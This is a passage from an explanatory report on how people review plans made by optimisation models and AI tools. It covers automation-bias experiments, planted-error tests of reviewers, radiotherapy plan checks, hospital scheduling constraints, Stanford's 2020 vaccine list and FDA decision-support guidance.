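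Two lessons from the research on predictions apply best to plans. Private information is important, and both kinds of mistake, accepting a bad plan and overriding a good one, need to be measured. The estimates of how well people and AI do together apply less well, because the tasks in those experiments resemble accepting or rejecting a plan, while building a replacement is closer to creating something new. For creative tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues found a small average gain from combining people and AI that could have been due to chance.

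### A rule for overriding

The evidence supports a simple rule:

1. Name the fact that the model lacks or the rule that the plan breaks.
2. Put it into the model and solve again.
3. Record the reason, both plans and what happened afterwards.

The emergency reserve passes the first step. "We will have stock left at the end of the sale" would not have passed at Zara, because the model already used the stock figures. A manager could still argue that the model omits a cost of leftover stock, such as storage, which would be a missing fact that someone could add.

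Solving the model again after a change keeps the rest of the plan consistent with it and shows how much it adds to the cost, which is 10 for the reserve. If vans have already left, the reviewer should fix those shipments at their actual values before solving, so that the new plan doesn't reassign goods already on the road. The reviewer should record temporary facts in the data and change the formulation only for permanent rules.

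Sometimes an experienced person feels that a plan is wrong but can't say why. Rejecting every such objection would waste knowledge that is hard to put into words. The reviewer can ask what the person would change, require the model to include that change, and compare the new plan's cost with the original's. If the supply manager wants C to get 15 units from each depot, the extra cost is only 5, and it may be sensible to agree. If the difference is large, the organisation should ask for a reason before accepting the change, unless the objection concerns safety and there is time to hold the plan.

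In an emergency, the reviewer should stop the van first. If someone then repairs the plan by hand, the repaired plan needs the same check against the written rules as any other, because it may break a rule that the original obeyed.

Recording the reason needn't take long. Hive's *How does the suggested box work in the fulfillment center*, a help page for warehouse software, explains that packers who reject the suggested box must first select a reason, such as "too big" or "too small". A longer form might discourage people from overriding and so increase overreliance. For the clinics, one sentence and the two costs would be enough.

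Estimating both overreliance and underreliance requires checking accepted plans as well as overrides. In the example of 200 plans, a review of the 22 overrides would find that 12 (55%) were justified, but it would miss the 18 wrong plans that the planner accepted. About one in ten accepted plans was wrong, so a random sample of 30 of them should include about three wrong plans.

It is also hard to know what a rejected plan would have achieved. The organisation can recalculate the plan's cost using the orders that actually arrived, but not how staff and clinics would have responded to it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues avoided this problem in two pricing experiments by varying whether managers' proposed changes took effect. Their first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and, to limit the business risk, blocked only changes that an algorithm expected to do relatively badly.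 The clinics' supplier could try something similar with bandages by letting a random half of the overrides take effect, but could not justify this with insulin.

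## Organising review so that people catch errors

Reviewers have to notice that something is wrong with a model's plan before they can identify which fact the model lacks. How often they notice depends on what the screen shows, in what order, and how long they have to look at it, all of which an organisation can change.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, as when a supply manager releases South's emergency reserve because the plan includes it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. A manager who waits for a warning before looking at clinic C won't notice that the two-depot rule is missing, because the model can't warn about a rule it doesn't contain.

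### Why attention falls when a tool is usually right

Suppose one weekly plan in 200 is wrong. A supply manager who checks every plan thoroughly will find a fault about once in four years. A manager who approves every plan unread will get the same result in all the other weeks and save an hour each week. Careful checking therefore brings almost no visible reward, and even less as the tool improves.

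In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained automation bias by the way people divide limited attention. On this view, a dispatcher who skims a plan while answering the phone isn't necessarily lazy or naive. The dispatcher attends to the call because it needs an answer and the tool's good record makes the plan seem not to need checking.

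The amount of work a correction takes also affects whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Planning software creates the same imbalance if reviewers can approve a plan with one click but must fill in a long form to override it.

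### What wrong advice does to trained people

Researchers usually test whether people catch errors by planting some in the advice and measuring how much worse people do. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

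| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so the percentages don't carry over to a working hospital. But reviewers clearly did worse when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy.

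*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect with a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

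In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower for their reasoning, after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors in the advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

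Every group in the trial received advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the level reached without advice.

Experience may sometimes help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave "unremarkable" ratings 63.3% of the time without AI but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers' rate was 63.3% in both conditions. With only nine readers, the study is weak evidence that expertise protects against AI errors.

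Failing to notice a missing constraint is an error of omission. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts marked medical terms in text, some from scratch and others with suggested labels already in place. Those who worked from scratch found a median of 64% of the harder compound terms, compared with 31% for those with suggestions. The experts with suggestions corrected many of the labels but looked less for terms that hadn't been labelled. A supply manager who starts from a finished list of constraints may likewise correct the listed constraints but look less for missing ones.

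A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which people check optimisation models written by a language model. The evidence on how to improve review therefore comes from other tasks, so an organisation has to test whether that evidence applies to its own plans.

### Judging first, or waiting

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the tool's is a **cognitive forcing function**, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers had to answer before seeing its suggestion, others waited 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison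 groups immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and one of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker picked the right one | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Worker followed the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made up for less than half of the loss caused by wrong advice. On the stricter measure, which also counted the replacement, workers followed wrong advice 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an early judgement to a delay. An early judgement seems better for a delivery plan, because nobody can form a view about 40 depots during a 30-second wait.

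Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference (57% correct against 56%). The averages imply that workers with forcing gave fewer right answers when the advice was good, roughly 67% instead of 72%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the same shifts applied to plans of which 5% are wrong, and that a wrong plan costs 200,000 and a needless rejection costs 1,000. Forcing would then save 0.05 × 0.19 × 200,000 = 1,900 per plan and cost about 0.95 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 48, but it would also take up the reviewer's time. It might well not be worthwhile for plans with lower stakes, such as those for bandages.

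Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex and tended to dislike the ones that helped them most. On the stricter measure, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much friction can reduce performance.

A supply manager can't work out a whole plan unaided, but can write down a few expectations before opening it, about where C's units should come from, which stock must stay put and roughly what the week should cost. A manager who has written that C should get some units from each depot is much more likely to notice a plan that sends C nothing from North.

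### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are cheap to check

An explanation should help a reviewer find the faulty step, but often it only makes the answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often their final answers matched the system's.

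| What came with the answer | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that benefit. Sources also help only those who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the others, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway. People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent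 (83.3%).

One remedy is to show reviewers arguments for and against the model's answer, though this gives them more to read. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers hard science problems with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong, and assigned 25 people to each type of explanation. Their figures imply that people accepted 53% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument in favour and 47% with arguments for and against. However, people who saw the model's full reasoning judged just as accurately overall (60.4%) as those who saw both sides, and each acceptance rate for wrong answers rests on only about 100 judgements. The paper's conclusion that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong.

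Offering alternatives can also backfire. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80% of answers followed the first diagnosis in the list, while about 30% followed the wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning or as a plain answer.

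Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 12.2 points above working alone. However, GPT-4 was right more often in that format (80% of cases) than with a plain answer (75%) or as the first item in a list (65%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared. The comparison of wrong advice rests on seven cases at most, but it is still a reason for caution about giving a busy manager a ranked portfolio of formulations, since the manager may choose the first one because of its position.

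In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from it, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which always crossed a wall if the route was wrong.

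In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, a 50 by 50 grid. In later studies, the reductions were larger when the explanation was easier to check. A route written out as "left, up, right" takes more work to check than a coloured line, though both contain the same information.

Of all these tasks, the maze is the most like checking a delivery plan. A person struggles to find the best route but can see at once that a line goes through a wall. The equivalent for the clinics is a sheet that puts each rule from the written record beside what the plan does:

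| Rule | Required | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| C from North | at least 10 | **0** |
| C from South | at least 10 | 30 |
| South's reserve | 10 left in store | 10 |

A language model's paragraph on why the plan saves money would take longer to read and might not mention the zero. Like the automatic check of the plan, the sheet must come from the written record, not from the model. Someone has to keep it up to date. It also can't show a rule that nobody has written down, so the manager's own expectations should come first.

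### Displayed confidence and training

A confidence figure shows reviewers where to focus, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment it did no better than an explanation alone. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier work in which confidence scores adjusted people's trust without improving their decisions.

A newer trial is more encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians, all with AI training, to judge six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three different language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't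 separate the effects of the two cues, and their true combined effect could be very small.

For an optimisation model, a traffic light could combine the automated tests with several language models' readings of the description. But if the description omits South's reserve, all of them may well agree on a wrong model, and a green light would then draw reviewers' attention away from it. It is safer to use the light to choose which plans get extra review than to let reviewers skip the plans it marks green.

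Training should teach reviewers what a particular tool gets wrong. The 20-hour course in the first of these trials was more general, and bad advice still lowered its graduates' scores by 14 points. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so the course may have helped, but not enough. In a more specific exercise, the supply manager would review ten old plans, some with real faults such as a missing rule or a cost in the wrong row, and see the answer after each. This takes an afternoon, and someone has to update the examples when the underlying language model changes.

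### Accountability and a second reviewer

People who expect to explain a decision have more to gain from checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability but gives no figures. In the fourth of Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies, 114 people relied less on wrong suggestions when correct answers earned more money, though being paid for accuracy is different from having to justify a decision to a manager. Accountability may also lead reviewers to reject sound plans for fear of blame, or leave them blamed for errors they had no means of seeing.

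It seems better to hold reviewers to account for the steps they took than for the outcome. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests watching for reviewers who accept or reject every suggestion, but adds that this may not change their underlying behaviour.

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of errors, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But if the second sees the first's approval, relaxes, and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, they miss 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, while using nearly twice the staff time of one review. The software should therefore hide the first decision until the second person has finished. Giving the reviewers different checks also helps. The supply manager can compare the plan with the rules while a clerk compares the stock figures with their source.

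Using a language model as the second reviewer costs less than using a person, but the model may also rely too heavily on another program's assurances. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models do this when they audit software.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

All these effects are averages from other people's tasks. An organisation can test its own reviewers by putting known faults into plans and counting how many they catch. Mutation testing evaluates automated tests in a similar way.

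The faults should resemble real ones. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) examined 100 wrong formulations from a small language model and found that in most of them the errors were confined to a small part of the formulation. A realistic test plan therefore has one error, such as a missing minimum for C, and is otherwise correct. The batch also needs correct plans, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

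Suppose the supplier mixes 20 faulty plans with 40 sound ones, and the supply manager catches 12 of the 20. The estimated detection rate is 12/20 = 60%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where p̂ is the observed share, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96:

```
p̂ + z²/2n  ±  z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )
──────────────────────────────────────────
                1 + z²/n
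```

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors planted to test them, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch runs from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%.

Even a wide interval may be enough to decide whether review is worth doing. If 5% of plans are wrong and each wrong plan loses 200,000, review prevents an average loss of between 3,900 and 7,800 per plan, far above the illustrative cost of 495. But the errors that reviewers miss still cost an average of between 2,200 and 6,100 per plan. If the supplier will tolerate up to 5,000, a test with twenty planted errors is too small to show whether it should keep using the tool.

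Small tests are even less reliable for comparing two review arrangements than for measuring one. If a manager catches 12 of 20 errors without a new rule sheet and 16 of 20 similar errors with it, the catch rate appears to rise by 20 percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 28 points either way.

An average detection rate can hide a serious weakness. In a test, a manager might catch eight of ten wrong figures but only four of ten missing rules, an average of 60%. If four in five of the tool's real errors are missing rules, the expected detection rate in real use is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%.

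At ten minutes a plan, this test takes the manager ten hours. It probably also overstates how well the manager catches errors in normal work, because the manager knows it is a test and one plan in three is faulty. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about mammography, where a reading list with more cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist realising it.

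Planting errors among everyday plans avoids much of this but is slow. A depot that plans on 250 days a year and plants an error in about one plan in 12 needs a year to plant 20 errors. It should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when, and its software must hold back every plan with a planted error, even if the reviewer approves it. For the clinics, which plan weekly, a separate session is the only practical option.

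### A workable arrangement

The supplier can set the time per review from its own test with planted errors. If the reviewers who caught the errors took about ten minutes, one person with four hours can review 24 plans. If 60 arrive, the supplier should move the least important ones to sampled review instead of cutting each check to four minutes. The reviewer writes down a few expectations, opens the plan beside the rule sheet, and only then sees any explanation or traffic light.

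The reviewer needs the authority to stop a plan without asking a superior or first proving what is wrong. Approving and stopping should take about the same number of clicks. If nobody has decided by the time the vans load, the software must not release the plan by default, because plans could then go out on busy mornings without anyone approving them. Managers should not set a target for the share of plans that reviewers accept.

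Nobody will stop a plan if the alternative is no delivery, so reviewers need a **manual fallback**. For the clinics, this could be a standing plan in which North sends 40 units to A and 20 to C, while South sends 30 to B and 10 to C. This plan costs 510, keeps South's reserve and meets the two-depot rule. It works only while orders and stocks stay near their usual levels, so staff should practise adjusting it by hand a few times a year. Otherwise, people who have relied on the tool for two years may forget how.

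The **log of overrides** should record the reason for each override, the original and revised plans, the outcome, how long the reviewer had the plan open, and any planted errors. A named person should read the log every month and have the power to get the model corrected, because reviewers learn that reporting is pointless if nobody acts on their reports.

Finally, some changes should trigger **re-validation** even if every recent plan looked fine.

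| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A written rule, or staff mention an unwritten one | The read-back, and a tiny case for that rule |
| A data source, unit or column name | The comparison of figures with their source |
| An input moves outside the range already tested | The tests at the new value, before the plan takes effect |
| The language model, solver library or formulation | The full set of tests |
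| The reviewer's screen or the people reviewing | The planted-error test |
| The number of overrides | A check of a random sample of accepted plans |

The third row would have caught the missing two-depot rule, because an alert for stock above 50 at South would have prompted a new test in the week stock rose to 60. Software can make that comparison every time new data arrive. Until the tests are finished, the supplier can use the standing plan or have a specialist check each new plan.

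The last row needs a threshold. If reviewers usually override five of 100 plans each month, ten or more overrides will occur by chance in about 3% of months, so a threshold of ten would cause a false alarm roughly every three years. A month with no overrides is even less likely, at 0.6%, and should prompt the same check.

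## Validation in healthcare

Radiotherapy departments routinely have people review the plans an optimiser produces, and researchers have planted errors in such plans to see how many the reviewers catch. About half of all cancer patients receive radiotherapy, according to *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*. A machine aims beams of radiation at the tumour from several directions, and planning software sets the strength of each part of each beam.

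### How a prescription becomes an optimisation model

The software divides the scanned part of the body into small cubes called voxels. If xⱼ is the strength of beam segment j, and Dᵢⱼ is the dose that one unit of that strength delivers to voxel i, then the voxel's total dose is

dᵢ = Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ xⱼ, with every xⱼ ≥ 0

The physician sets goals and limits for these doses, measured in gray (Gy). *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for prostate cancer that includes these values.

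| Part of the body | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Target | Median dose within 1% of 60 Gy, and at least 57 Gy to 98% of the volume |
| Bladder | No more than 50% of the volume gets 40 Gy, and no more than 15% gets 60 Gy |
| Rectum | No more than 50% of the volume gets 40 Gy, and no more than 3% gets 60 Gy |

A modeller can write the bladder's first limit as a constraint by giving each of its N voxels a yes-or-no variable zᵢ, which must equal 1 if the voxel gets more than 40 Gy:

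dᵢ ≤ 40 + M·zᵢ for each bladder voxel, and Σ zᵢ ≤ 0.5N

Here M is a number large enough that the limit no longer applies when zᵢ is 1. Applying such limits to thousands of voxels slows the solver, so planning software usually turns many of them into penalties in the objective, which the optimiser balances against one another.

Suppose a single beam gives the rectum 80% of the dose t that it gives the target, and the software minimises

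a(60 − t)² + b(0.8t − 40)²

The planner chooses the weights a and b. If they are equal, the best plan gives the target 56.1 Gy and the rectum 44.9 Gy. If a is ten times b, the target gets 59.4 Gy and the rectum 47.5 Gy. Each plan is optimal for its weights, but the first falls short of the 57 Gy the target needs, and the second exposes the rectum to more radiation. Real plans use many beam angles, which reduces this conflict, but the planner still has to choose the weights.

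### What the physician and the physicist check

The physician decides what to treat and how much radiation each organ may receive. *Group consensus peer review in radiation oncology* lists target volumes, margins, organ limits and prescription doses among the more subjective decisions, where physicians differ and errors can do serious harm. Colleagues therefore often review these decisions. The margin is a few millimetres of tissue around the prostate that the plan treats as part of the target, because the prostate moves and the patient's position varies slightly each time.

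*Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* explains that the physicist independently compares the plan with the clinical goals and verifies its technical details. There is a lot to check because, by an estimate the article cites, there are about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

### How many planted errors reviewers catch

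In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts. They drew on real incident reports and chose errors that scored highest for frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a normal treatment and caught 67% of the errors (95% interval 58% to 75%).

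| Planted error | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Wrong centre point for the beams in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The width of the last interval implies that only about six reviews involved the wrong scan, so the true detection rate could be well above zero. The pattern is still plausible, because a physicist can spot a wrong dose by comparing the planned dose with the prescription, but when the plan starts from the wrong scan, every later figure is based on that scan and agrees with the others.

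*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which physicians missed 45% of simulated errors when reviewing their colleagues' treatment plans at meetings called "chart rounds".

Court and colleagues tested whether physicists catch errors when software does nearly all the planning. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A user enters the prescription and margins, and the tool outlines the organs and produces the plan. They made plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five. Some had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, others had a margin of 3 mm all round instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, and one had both errors. Five physicists reviewed the plans in their usual software, without the form that showed what the user had entered.

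By the researchers' count, the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. Only 12 of their 43 warnings were therefore right, and the proportion would be lower in a clinic where fewer than one plan in five has a wrong margin.

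The faulty plans looked sound because they met the dose goals for the target as the user had defined it. That definition was wrong, a binding error, so the optimiser produced good plans for the wrong region. When the researchers measured the dose to the correct target, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target was 56.2 Gy rather than 59.0 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

Extra cues didn't help. For half of the patients, the researchers put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name, but the reviewers paid little attention to these labels. Adding a reference outline 5 mm around the organ didn't reduce false alarms either. Margins are hard to measure by hand in three dimensions, and different planning systems draw the same margin slightly differently.

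The test was demanding because the physicists didn't have the entry form, which would have let them compare the 3 mm margin with the protocol in seconds. The researchers withheld the form because they expect some reviewers not to look at it in practice. All five physicists came from one institution, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the result favours checking the margin when someone enters it. The researchers' first two proposals, neither yet tested, are default margins for each hospital and an alert when a user changes one. Software could also compare every margin with the protocol, leaving the physicist to ask whether a difference was deliberate.

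### Choosing a plan for a real patient

Physicians may judge a treatment plan differently when they are about to use it. Chris McIntosh and colleagues measured this at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto in a *Nature Medicine* study. UHN, the hospital network that includes the centre, describes the method in *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021). The researchers' program learned from the plans of 99 earlier prostate patients and inferred each new plan from the most similar of them. For 100 patients, the treating physicians compared the program's plan with one made by a radiation therapist, without knowing which was which.

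Physicians chose the computed plan 83% of the time when the patient had already finished treatment and the choice had no consequences, but 61% of the time when they were choosing the plan the patient would receive. Overall, they considered 89% of the computed plans acceptable, and the computed process took 47 hours instead of 118.

The physicians didn't know which plan was computed, so distrust of machines is unlikely to explain the drop unless they could recognise the computed plans. They may have looked more carefully at details that could harm a patient. The two groups also contained different patients. If each group had about 50 patients, as the overall preference of 72% suggests, the margin of error on the 22-point gap is about 17 points either way, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

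The study measured which plans physicians preferred, so it can't show whether their choices in live use were better for patients. The researchers also didn't insert errors to test whether physicians would catch them. Hospitals can still learn from the study that physicians may accept computed plans more often in a supplier's demonstration than in the clinic. McIntosh and his co-author Thomas Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, a radiotherapy software company, but a seller would have little reason to exaggerate their main warning. The hospital now uses computed plans for most of its prostate patients. Building the software took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with the process took more than two years.

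Newer systems automate more of the work. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* reports a one-click process whose plans fall within the variation between human investigators. This is a weak standard if the investigators disagree widely, and *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes variation between physicians as the biggest obstacle to deciding which plans are clinically acceptable.

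Reviewers may also call a plan "acceptable" when it still needs changes. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy* describes a 2021 system that plans where to implant radioactive seeds in the prostate. Reviewers accepted 90% of its plans, but 60% needed minor changes and 30% major ones, which suggests that none of the accepted plans was ready to use. A buyer should ask how many plans were used without changes.

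### Operating theatres and nurse rosters

Hospitals also use optimisation models to schedule operations and staff. These models can harm patients if they omit a clinical rule or use wrong estimates of how long operations take.

Suppose an operating theatre is open for 480 minutes, and the model schedules three operations that last 150 minutes each on average. The average total is 450 minutes, so the plan is feasible. But if each operation's duration has a standard deviation of 40 minutes and the durations are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 40 × √3, or about 69 minutes. If durations are roughly normally distributed, the theatre will overrun on about one day in three. If the model also omits 15 minutes of cleaning between operations, the true average total is 480 minutes and the theatre will overrun half the time.

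A safer constraint leaves room for this variation:

Σμ + 1.28 × √(Σσ²) ≤ 480

Here μ is an operation's average duration and σ is its standard deviation. The factor 1.28 limits the risk of an overrun to 10%. The three operations would need 539 minutes under this rule, so the model would schedule only two. Fewer patients would then face a late cancellation, but others would wait longer for surgery. The hospital has to decide what risk of an overrun it will accept. It should also estimate μ and σ from its own records, because a supplier's averages may be too short for a teaching hospital where trainees operate.

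Leaving a rule out of a model can do as much harm as using a wrong duration. For example, all three patients on a surgical list might need an intensive-care bed after surgery when only two beds are free. A model that checks only theatre time will accept this list, and staff may not discover the conflict until the third patient has fasted for the operation.

Rosters have the same weakness. Suppose a ward has 12 nurses, three of whom can manage a ventilator, and needs four nurses on every shift. If the model does not account for that skill and in effect picks four nurses at random, about a quarter of shifts will have nobody who can manage a ventilator, or about five a week with three shifts a day. A model that minimises cost could do worse, because nurses with extra skills often earn more. A one-line constraint would require at least one of the three on every shift. A reviewer can test for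 it by marking all three as on leave, which should make every roster infeasible.

### Stanford's vaccine list

Sometimes the most useful check is to count who gets what. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses of the first Covid-19 vaccine for its staff and ranked employees with a scoring formula. Ross and Brodwin (2020) explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that people wrote the rules and the tool applied them. The tool used neither a solver nor machine learning. The resulting list included only seven of 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who were treating Covid-19 patients, but included some staff who were working from home.

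Stanford Medicine's vaccine allocation formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). It considered age, state guidelines and how common Covid-19 was in each job and department. Staff over 65 or under 25 got extra points, but most residents are between those ages. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that residents also had no assigned location to enter in the calculation.

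A solver would not have prevented the mistake, because it would have produced the same list from the same scores. Choosing the 5,000 people with the highest total score is a simple optimisation problem, and its solution is the top 5,000 names in the ranking.

Counting the names by job, up to the actual number of doses, would have revealed the problem in minutes. The Stanford Daily reports that, according to a department chair, most residents fell within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders didn't realise that almost none fell within the first 5,000. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist whom Ross and Brodwin interviewed, suggested that Stanford could also have sent staff the tool before using it and asked them to enter their own job, age and level of training.

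Someone may have noticed the error in time to correct it. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) quotes a letter from Stanford's chief residents, who wrote that leaders had admitted the error on Tuesday 15 December, three days before vaccinations were due to start. Stanford Health Care's chief medical officer declined to comment on this to The Stanford Daily. He said the first lists had been meant for review, but people had taken them as final. If so, Stanford had planned a review but had no effective way to hold the list back until the review was finished.

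The count doesn't show who should have come first. Ross and Brodwin suggest that the formula was meant to prevent deaths rather than infections, which favours older staff. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, thought it gave too much weight to the risk of serious illness and too little to the risk of infection, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. At UCSF, a hospital in San Francisco, a group including doctors, administrators and ethics experts decided who had priority. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and residents. A committee can also choose badly, but this one began by asking who was most exposed. Stanford asked department heads much the same question after its residents protested.

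### What the FDA guidance covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets four conditions that Congress put into law. To fall outside the definition, the software must:

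- not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
- enable the clinician to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by stating the software's purpose, users and required data, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. For an optimisation model, this information would reasonably include the constraints and weights as well as the patient's figures.

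The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias increases under time pressure. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

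Radiotherapy planning software is the guidance's first example of a device. It fails the first three conditions because it analyses scans and generates a specific treatment plan. The software remains a device even if a clinician reviews the plan.

Software that recommends drugs from a patient's record might meet all four conditions and so avoid FDA oversight. The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, and FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. Even when clinicians can check, they don't always do so, as the physicists in Court and colleagues' study showed.

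Another provision of the same law excludes software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling. A theatre schedule or nurse roster may therefore come from software that the FDA has never examined, even though a rule missing from the software could harm a patient.

### Professional standards for plan checks

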